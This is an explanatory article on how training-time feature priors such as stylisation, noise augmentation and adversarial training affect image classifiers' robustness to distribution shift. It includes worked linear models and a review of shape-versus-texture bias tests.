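# How training-time feature priors affect the robustness of neural networks under distribution shift

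## What a feature prior is and how it could affect robustness

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the correct labels. The network's accuracy on new examples from the same source is its in-distribution accuracy. In use, the network may be given other kinds of images, such as foggy street scenes, badly compressed files or pencil drawings. This difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. The less a network's accuracy falls under a shift, the more robust the network is to that shift.

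One popular account holds that a network's robustness depends on which patterns it relies on. A photograph of a cat contains many patterns that go with the label "cat", such as the outline, the ears, the fur and perhaps the sofa underneath. Some of them survive fog or a change of medium better than others. If training steers the network away from the fragile patterns, it must rely on the sturdier ones and should lose less accuracy when the data change. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave this account its best-known form in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They found that standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs, the usual design for images at the time) classify mostly by texture. When they trained a network on images with the texture replaced, it did better on damaged images. They attributed this to noise, rain and snow easily distorting local texture while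 leaving an object's shape relatively stable. The same reasoning still motivates new training methods, including the one in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025).

### Features, families and priors

A feature is a pattern in the input that a network can use to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines features formally for problems with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that maps an image x to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For example, f could measure how furry the animal in the image is. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. Suppose that cats (+1) and dogs (−1) are equally common, and that f(x) equals the correct label for 90% of the images in each class and the opposite label for the rest. The average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so f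 is a very useful feature.

Suppose an adversary can change every image within a fixed limit and always picks the change that moves f furthest towards the wrong label. If the average of y · f(x) stays above zero, the feature is robust. If the adversary can flip f on every image, the average drops to −1 and f is non-robust, because it predicts the label on untouched images but a small adversarial change reverses it. The classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robust. In this scheme, a network can stop depending on a feature either by no longer computing it or by computing it and giving it a weight near zero.

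A feature family is a group of features of one kind, such as texture, shape, colour or high-frequency detail (the fine variation in brightness from one pixel to the next). The families overlap because researchers define them by different criteria. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. Frequency depends on spatial scale, and whether a feature is non-robust depends on which alterations the adversary is allowed to make. A cat's fur, for example, is a texture with plenty of high-frequency detail, and some of its patterns may also be non-robust. However, the definitions don't guarantee that a method aimed at one of these families will affect the others.

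A feature prior is anything in the training method, data processing or architecture that makes a network favour some feature families over others. Architecture counts because a convolutional network favours small, localised patterns even before training. The term comes from *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021), which combines networks with different preferences. Jain and colleagues observed that several lines of research restrict the features a model may use, whether by suppressing texture, avoiding non-robust features or confining the network to part of the frequency spectrum, and proposed that each imposes a feature prior. A feature prior need not improve robustness to a given shift. Jain and colleagues built one that favours shape, by reducing photographs to their edges, and another that favours texture, by limiting the network to small patches.

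### Three interventions on one photograph

Take a photograph of a tabby cat with the label "cat".

Stylisation replaces a photograph's texture and colours with those of another picture but keeps its layout. Geirhos and colleagues stylised every image in their training set, using paintings chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A tabby might keep its outline but have brushstrokes in place of fur. The label is still "cat", but the brushstrokes have nothing to do with cats, so texture no longer predicts the label.

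Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images. Speckle noise, one variant, multiplies each pixel of the cat image by 1 + x, where x is drawn from a normal distribution. This hides much of the fine detail in the fur but leaves the outline of the head easy to see.

Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images. At each training step, an algorithm takes an image, such as a picture of a cat, and searches for the pixel changes within a set size limit that most raise the current network's loss. The network then trains on the altered image, still labeled "cat". The limit can be as small as 4/255 of the brightness range for each pixel, so the picture looks much the same to a person.

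Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y), the loss on image x with label y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest L(x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ to the image. Because an adversary can manipulate non-robust features to mislead the network, Ilyas and colleagues view this objective as explicitly preventing the network from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

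Training can also impose a feature prior without changing the images. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) attaches a small side classifier to an early layer of the network. This classifier predicts the label from one spot of the image at a time, and training penalises the early layer when the prediction is correct. The penalty discourages the layer from encoding local cues, such as a patch of fur that is enough to identify a cat.

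### Four kinds of shift

Most of the relevant experiments use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Several test sets use the same classes but differ from ImageNet in other ways.

Common corruptions are non-adversarial damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. A network's score for each kind is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network used in many of these experiments,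 scores 76.7. Mean corruption error averages over damage chosen without regard to the network, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change that could be tailored to it.

A change in rendering keeps the class of object but alters the medium. Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each class. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so a network trained only on ImageNet encounters very few such pictures in training. The feature-prior account clearly predicts that networks relying on texture will do poorly on these datasets, since a line drawing of a cat, for example, has no fur texture to recognise.

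Newly collected photographs are a milder change. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs, known as ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. Part of that drop may come from how the set was built. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that correcting for statistical biases in the procedure shrinks the drop to 3.6%. The procedure doesn't single out texture or any other family of features, so the account gives little reason to expect that discouraging one would help.

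The fourth kind of shift changes the link between a cue and the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each type of bird is on each background equally often. If water and waterbird are coded as +1, and land and landbird as −1, the average product of background and label is 0.9 in training and 0 in the test. The background is a misleading cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use; the literature usually speaks of a "spurious correlation". A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training set,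 but only 60.0% on the worst combination. The images are undamaged and both types of background appear in training, so a prior against texture or fine detail could help only if it happened to weaken the background cue more than the bird.

### Three claims in one

The account joins three claims, and each of them can fail while another holds:

1. The intervention reduces the network's use of a feature family.
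2. Robustness to a given shift rises.
3. Robustness rises because the use of that family fell.

Evidence about which features a network uses depends on the test. In the best-known test, the network classifies images whose cues conflict, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled that image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Adversarial training strongly increases the preference for shape on this test, but has no significant effect on it in the revised test from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead removes shape, texture or colour from the images in turn and measures how far accuracy falls.

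Whether robustness rises also depends on the yardstick. Hendrycks and colleagues compared all three interventions on ImageNet-R, against ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes:

| Training | Error on photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| With stylisation | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
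| With adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |

Adversarial training is the most robust of the four if robustness is measured by the gap, but it makes the most errors on the renditions. Its gap is small mainly because it makes three times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. A network that guessed at random would have hardly any gap. The same ambiguity affects ImageNet-C. ResNets make far fewer errors on it than AlexNet, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness had declined from AlexNet to ResNet when they counted only the errors added by the damage to the images. Judging an intervention that lowers in-distribution accuracy therefore requires both the gap and the total error under shift.

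The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Stylisation reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 58.5%. AugMix, which chains simple random operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number of tones, reduced it to 58.9%, and a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 58.7% with no special treatment of the images. These three different changes gave nearly the same improvement, and we cannot tell from error rates alone whether texture use fell in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the gains from augmentation to "biasing networks away from natural textures through diverse data augmentation", which does not separate two possible causes, less texture and more diversity. Their experiment on photographs of shopfronts is also ambiguous. Networks trained on North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the augmentations helped much. They leave two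 explanations open. Augmentation may mostly reduce reliance on texture, which is not what changes between countries, or the augmentations may have been too narrow to cover a change in building style.

### Rival explanations

Five other explanations could account for a gain in robustness after one of these interventions.

- The training images resemble the test images, so that a network with practice on grainy photographs does well on grainy photographs whatever features it uses.
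- The training images are more varied, and variety helps no matter which feature family it disturbs.
- The network becomes smoother, meaning that a small change to the input in any direction changes its output less.
- The intervention reweights existing features: the decision comes to depend more on some that the network had already learned, and no new ones appear.
- Robustness follows from higher in-distribution accuracy or from broader training data, and the feature prior contributes nothing of its own.

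Noise augmentation may improve results on ImageNet-C partly because it resembles the test corruptions, three of which, out of 15, are forms of noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions but allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, that can still be similar to them. The penalty on local patterns avoids this problem because it adds no altered images. Wang and colleagues applied it to AlexNet for five further passes through ImageNet, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. A texture-suppressing prior can therefore come with a gain that resemblance does not explain, though this gain is very small and the extra training may account for some of it.

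Reweighting is plausible because a network's learned features and the classifier on top of them can play separable roles. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes this in its review of work that retrains only the last layer.

Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the original test set minus 20.2 points. A better classifier can therefore be expected to do better on the new photographs even if its preference among feature families stays the same. For this reason, later comparisons use effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. The effect of broader training data is harder to isolate because those data may also resemble the test images more closely. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts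 in Image Classification* (2020), some models trained on huge collections of web images beat every other approach on ImageNet-R, but it is unclear how many drawings, toys and paintings those collections already contained.

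## A two-feature model in which the effect can be calculated

A classifier that adds up a few known features can be solved by hand. Its weights show which features it uses, and a formula gives its accuracy under a given shift. In this setting, the popular account is right about some shifts and badly wrong about others.

Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, each half the time, and that feature i has the value

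x_i = m_i · y + noise.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s_i and is independent of everything else. The feature's amplitude, m_i, is how far the feature moves with the label. The classifier computes the score w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … and outputs its sign. Least squares finds the weights that minimise the average of (y − w·x)².

### Input noise as a penalty on the weights

Noise augmentation adds a fresh random number e_i, with mean zero and variance v, to every feature of every training example. The error on an example then becomes y − w·x − w·e. Squaring this and averaging over the added noise gives

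average of (y − w·x)² + v · (w_1² + w_2² + …).

The cross term drops out because the added noise has mean zero and is independent of the example. Training on noisy inputs therefore has the same solution as ridge regression, which trains on clean inputs with a penalty v‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that the equivalence is exact for linear regression. But with a finite number of noisy copies of each example, it is approximate and improves with more copies.

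To find the weights, set the derivative with respect to each w_i to zero:

(s_i² + v) · w_i = m_i · (1 − m·w), where m·w = m_1w_1 + m_2w_2 + …

The last factor is the same for every feature, so w_i is proportional to m_i / (s_i² + v).

The penalty is also a prior in the statistical sense. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains that ridge regression gives the most probable weights if the errors in y are Gaussian and each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. More added noise corresponds to a narrower prior. Labels of ±1 don't have Gaussian errors, so here the correspondence is only between formulas. A feature with a small amplitude needs a large weight to influence the score, and this prior makes large weights improbable.

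### A large noisy feature and a small clean one

Let feature A have m = 1 and s = 0.5, and let feature B have m = 0.1 and s = 0.02. A could stand for a rough outline and B for a faint but very regular texture. On its own, A gives the right label 97.7% of the time. B is almost never wrong, because its mean lies five standard deviations from zero.

Without added noise, the weights of A and B are proportional to 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250. A feature's average contribution to the score is its weight times its amplitude, which is 4 for A and 25 for B, so B dominates. With noise of variance v = 0.25, the weights become 1/0.5 = 2 and 0.1/0.2504 ≈ 0.4, and the contributions become 2 and 0.04, so the classifier depends almost entirely on A.

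Accuracy is the probability that the score has the right sign, which depends on the score's mean divided by its standard deviation. After noise augmentation the mean is 2.04 and the standard deviation on clean examples is √(2² × 0.25 + 0.4² × 0.0004) ≈ 1.00. Because the score is Gaussian, accuracy is 97.9%. If B points to the wrong label in use, the mean becomes 2 − 0.04 = 1.96 and accuracy is 97.5%. If A points to the wrong label instead, the mean is −1.96 and accuracy is 2.5%. The same steps give the other entries below.

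| Training | Unchanged data (%) | B reverses (%) | A reverses (%) | Noise of variance 0.25 in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| With noise | 97.9 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 92.3 |
| With noise, B ten times larger | 100.0 | 11.7 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| With noise, 1,000 copies of B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The change in weights reduces the use of B. It raises accuracy from about 0% to 97.5% when B reverses, but lowers it from about 100% to 2.5% when A reverses. A test that reversed only B would therefore seem to fully confirm the popular account, since only the change in weights could have caused the improvement. The penalty v‖w‖² doesn't depend on the label, as Wager and colleagues prove for a wider class of models, so it can't select the feature that will stay valid and instead favours the one with the larger amplitude.

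Noise at test time is a different kind of shift because it damages features according to their amplitude. It swamps B but leaves much of A intact. A prior that favours large amplitudes works well under this shift, raising accuracy from 59.2% to 92.3%. This gain involves both a change in how the classifier uses the features and a similarity between the training and test data. The two can't be separated in the linear model, because training on noisy inputs improves the classifier only by changing its weights.

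The third row of the table shows the effect of multiplying B by ten, to m = 1 and s = 0.2, which increases its amplitude without adding information. Ordinary least squares gives the enlarged B a weight one tenth as large, so accuracy on unchanged data and under both reversals stays the same. With noise augmentation, however, the enlarged B contributes 3.4 to the score, compared with 2 from A, and reversing B lowers accuracy to 11.7%.

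Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose B appears in 1,000 places, as a texture might across an image, and independent random noise is added to each. The classifier can average the copies, which divides the variance of the added noise by 1,000. B then contributes 0.1² / (0.0004 + 0.00025) ≈ 15.4 and dominates again. Independent pixel noise may therefore do little to reduce the influence of a texture that fills the image, even if the texture is faint at any one pixel.

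Speckle noise grows with the feature, so the penalty on w_i² is instead v times the average of x_i². With v = 0.25, B still contributes about 3.3 and A about 1.8, and accuracy is 8% when B is reversed. Rescaling B does not change these results. The features that noise discourages therefore depend on its type as well as its strength.

### Adversarial training and the threshold

For a linear classifier and squared loss, adversarial training chooses w so as to minimise

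average of max (y − w·(x + δ))², over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i.

This limit uses the l-infinity norm, which measures a change by the largest amount it adds to or takes from any single feature. The worst change shifts every feature by the full ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The error grows by ε|w_i| for each feature, so the objective becomes the average of

(|y − w·x| + ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + …))².

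If a feature has m_i below ε, raising its weight from zero to a small u brings the score closer to the label by at most u·m_i on average, but allows the adversary to add u·ε to the error. The loss therefore rises, and a negative weight raises it even more. Because the loss is convex in the weights (every local minimum is a global minimum), a larger weight can't do better than zero either, so the best weight is exactly zero.

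With ε = 0.2, adversarial training drops B and keeps A. Accuracy is 97.7% on unchanged data, 97.7% if B reverses and 2.3% if A reverses. Under attack, accuracy is 94.5%, whereas the classifier fitted by ordinary least squares is almost always wrong. In this example, adversarial training helps when B reverses and hurts when A reverses about as much as noise augmentation does.

Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely removes them, whereas this penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, sets some to exactly zero. It closely resembles the lasso, a standard method for choosing a few variables out of many. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues compared the two in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, and the fitted weights were almost indistinguishable as the penalty grew. They also derived the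 threshold for ε at which every weight becomes zero, which for labels of ±1 is the largest amplitude of any feature.

The effect depends on which norm limits the adversary's change. If the limit is on its Euclidean length (the l2 norm), the penalty acts on the length of the weight vector, and the solutions look like those of ridge regression. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows in a linear model that l-infinity training increases reliance on misleading cues only when these have a larger scale than the valid features. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar threshold without assuming squared loss. The linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on two Gaussian classes under an l-infinity attack subtracts ε from the size of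 each feature's mean and sets to zero any mean whose size is less than ε.

### Many weak features against one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a related model to argue that making a classifier adversarially robust can reduce its accuracy. The first feature, x_1, equals the label y with probability p, for example 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one of these weak features predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift each feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can change every weak feature's mean from η·y to −η·y, so that their average points to the wrong label. The same shift is too small to reverse the sign of x_1, which is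 always ±1.

The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If accuracy on unchanged data is at least 1 − δ, accuracy against this adversary is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and 99% accuracy on unchanged data, the bound is 19%.

The attack works because it makes examples look exactly like genuine examples of the other class. When a positive example with a correct x_1 is attacked, x_1 stays positive but the weak features point to the negative class. The same combination occurs naturally in negative examples whose x_1 is wrong. Examples with a wrong x_1 make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore assign at least four fifths of such inputs to the class the weak features indicate, which is the wrong class for the attacked ones. So of the 95% of examples with a correct x_1, at most a fifth (19% of the data)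 are still classified correctly after the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a support vector machine in this model. This linear classifier penalises examples that lie too close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on unchanged data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal p.

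Training with random noise would instead make the classifier rely relatively more on the weak features. When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the least-squares formula gives a contribution to the score of 9 from the weak features together and 4.3 from the strong one. Added noise of variance 0.25 reduces these to 7.2 and 1.8. The weak features lose proportionally less because they are already so noisy that a little more makes hardly any difference, and averaging removes most of it. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both discouraged B, but here they have opposite effects.

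A small experiment supports the threshold on real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training with brightness changes of up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, concentrated the weight on a few strongly correlated pixels. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was also robust. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy on unchanged images but reduced robustness. Because this test removed the weak features without adversarial training, it is good evidence that removing them causes the robustness. However, the experiment tested attacks on a linear classifier, not a natural shift.

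Other researchers have disputed the wider claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image benchmarks, because pictures of different classes are almost never close enough for a small change to turn one into the other. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the adversary in the model doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If x_1 is already wrong and the attack reverses the other evidence, the altered input is more likely to belong to the other class. Both objections weaken the case that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy, but they don't affect the threshold, because it concerns which features a linear classifier uses once training includes the adversary.

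### Replacing a feature with a random draw

In the model, stylisation corresponds to replacing B in each training example with a value drawn at random from B's overall distribution, independently of the label and of A. The average of y·x_B is then zero. This average replaces m_i in the formula for the weights, so B's weight is also zero, whatever its amplitude. The weight stays zero even if B is repeated 1,000 times, provided that the draw replaces all the copies.

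Replacing B with a random draw in only half of the training examples reduces its weight from 250 to 6.3, on the scale where A's weight is 4. Accuracy is then 99.0% on unchanged data and 95.4% if B reverses. Partial replacement is about one percentage point more accurate on unchanged data than noise augmentation with v = 0.25, but it protects slightly less against the reversal.

The method requires someone to decide which feature to replace. Replacing B is the right choice if B fails in use, but if A fails instead, completely replacing B leaves the classifier with 2.3% accuracy. Stylising a real image also replaces B less cleanly than a random draw does, since it may leave some of the original texture or damage the outline.

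### Smoothness in deep networks

In a linear classifier, w_i is both the importance of feature i and the slope of the score with respect to it. The penalty v‖w‖² is therefore both a feature prior against features that need large weights and a smoothness penalty that keeps the slopes small. These descriptions are equivalent, so no experiment on a linear classifier could distinguish between them as explanations.

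For a neural network, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived an approximate version of the result. Tikhonov regularisation is a general name for penalties on the derivatives of a function. Let f(x) be the network's output, and expand f(x + e) in powers of the noise e. The terms with a single power of e average to zero. Two terms in v remain, one with the squared slopes and one with the curvature of f multiplied by the difference between output and label. At the minimum, the output for each input nearly equals the average label for it, so the curvature term is negligible. What remains is the ordinary loss plus

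v · average of the sum of squared slopes of f with respect to the inputs.

The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to match the average label. It describes only the minimum, and a real training run may stop elsewhere. With other losses, the penalty changes even for a linear classifier. Wager and colleagues show that in logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of a label, noise adds a penalty of approximately ‖w‖² times a sum of p(1 − p) over the examples. This penalty is smaller when the predictions are confident, so training can reduce it without reducing the weights.

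A function can rely entirely on one feature and still have a small average squared slope over the data. The function tanh(100·x_B), which depends only on feature B, climbs steeply from −1 to +1 around zero and is nearly flat elsewhere. B is usually close to ±0.1, where the function is flat, so the function's average squared slope is only about 0.03. The same function applied to feature A, tanh(100·x_A), has an average squared slope of about 14 because A is much more often near zero. Bishop's penalty therefore favours the function that relies on B, although both features have the same pair of amplitudes as before.

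A is still the more reliable feature under strong noise. With added noise of variance 0.25, the sign of A is right 92% of the time and the sign of B only 58%. The standard deviation of this noise, 0.5, is five times B's amplitude, so noisy inputs often land on the steep part of the function, which barely affects the slopes at the clean examples. We therefore can't use a result about small noise to predict the effect of strong noise. For the same reason, measuring how smooth a deep network is around its training images can't replace testing which features it uses.

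### Features that are easy to learn

The model also takes the features as given, whereas a deep network has to learn them, and ordinary training already favors some features over others at this stage. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which its sign matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. They varied availability by enlarging a feature or by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the model had to undo.

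In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut was more available but equally or less predictive. A model's bias was how much more it relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little bias. Networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units were already biased towards the shortcut, and the bias grew with depth. If the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature even when it was less predictive.

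Their theoretical analysis gives a reason. It approximates a very wide two-layer network by a kernel method, in which a fixed measure of similarity between inputs determines the predictions. With linear units, the scale of a feature has no effect on the network's relative sensitivity to it. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger amplitude m_i, the product of scale and class separation. A has ten times the amplitude of B, so a ReLU network may rely more on A even without added noise, whereas ordinary least squares relies much more on B. The proof assumes small variances and uses an approximate kernel, so it is only a rough guide for these two features. Still, an intervention can't do much to reduce the use of a feature that the network hardly used, so an experiment needs to measure feature use before and after the intervention.

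Availability also depends on how much of an image a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds images, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the recognition of birds on the "wrong" background. These changes affected how the networks used features without adding noise or an adversary.

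Availability is harder to define and measure outside such controlled settings. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts the same distinction, notes that there is no agreed definition of a "simple" feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises as a shortcut becomes more strongly correlated with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. Amplitude and noise are known in the two-feature model, but for texture and shape in a photograph, researchers have to estimate their equivalents from the network's behaviour.

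## Testing whether a network relies on shape or texture

Researchers test whether a network relies on shape or texture by altering the images it classifies. Some put shape and texture in conflict and record which one the network's prediction matches. Others remove one of the two and measure how far accuracy falls. These methods have led to apparently opposite conclusions about a standard ResNet-50.

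### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first compared people and networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain little or no texture. People recognised them much better. This result is hard to interpret, because a network trained on photographs has never seen a line drawing and may fail simply because the image looks unfamiliar. They therefore designed a test in which every image contains both cues:

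1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and elephant, and 48 texture images, three for each category. The elephant textures are patches of skin, while a bottle texture is a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only images that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly.
2. They merged pairs of images by style transfer. This method adjusts an image step by step until a separate network's responses match the object photograph in layout and the texture image in the statistics of its small patterns. A cat and a patch of elephant skin give a cat with elephant skin.
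3. People and networks assigned each of the 1,280 resulting images to one of the 16 categories.
4. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. All other answers drop out, as do the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category.

Ten people each classified all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture, and participants were told there was no right answer. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks had lower shape biases: 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

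Two control experiments support the human result. In one, ten other people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. In the other, 32 people classified texture-filled silhouettes on a white background. They too favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than on style-transfer images.

The shape bias leaves out the many answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) gave the same images to their own ResNet-50. It chose the shape category for 11.7% of them, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

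### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues dispute the texture bias. They object that style transfer copies more than texture. From a picture of many chairs, it also copies the chairs' colours and parts of their outlines, so the answer "chair" may depend on any of these. The texture also covers the background, which gives a network more places to detect texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

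The filled silhouettes partly support the objection about the background, since the networks' texture bias weakened when the background was white. But Geirhos and colleagues warn that shape and texture are harder to tell apart in those images. The objection about the icons is untested, because Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own study but showed people no conflicting images. We therefore don't know how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

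Their more basic objection is that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict without relying on that cue to recognise ordinary images. To measure this reliance, they took 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the patches disrupts the overall outline. Using a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel. Applying a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges, reduces texture. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the images, and each person saw only one version of each photograph.

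The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the intact ones. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text.

| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
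| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduces texture but only 28% when the shuffle disrupts local shape. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe, which is longer and uses more varied augmentation, raises the 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this dependence. However, modern training does not guarantee this improvement, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 keep only 24% and 22% of their accuracy under the shuffle.

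The comparison between 28% and 80% is weaker because the two treatments differ in strength. On the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture. Some of the gap may therefore come from the harsher treatment of shape. Comparing networks with each other or with people avoids this problem because all were tested on the same alterations.

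Shuffling also adds straight edges between the patches. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these and 7% on photographs that were actually shuffled, so the added edges explain much of the loss but not all of it. With modern training, the scores were 55% and 34%. Modern training therefore hardly helps with the edges themselves. But it includes augmentations that erase rectangles from images or paste in rectangles from other images, which may help a network recognise displaced pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between the augmentations and the test could affect their results.

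The results also depend on the number of categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard network keeps an average of 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Reducing texture causes nearly twice as much loss as it does with 16 categories, perhaps because a network needs the texture of fur to tell two breeds of dog apart but not to tell a dog from a car. Local shape still matters more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras and spiders' webs are among the classes that depend unusually little on local shape.

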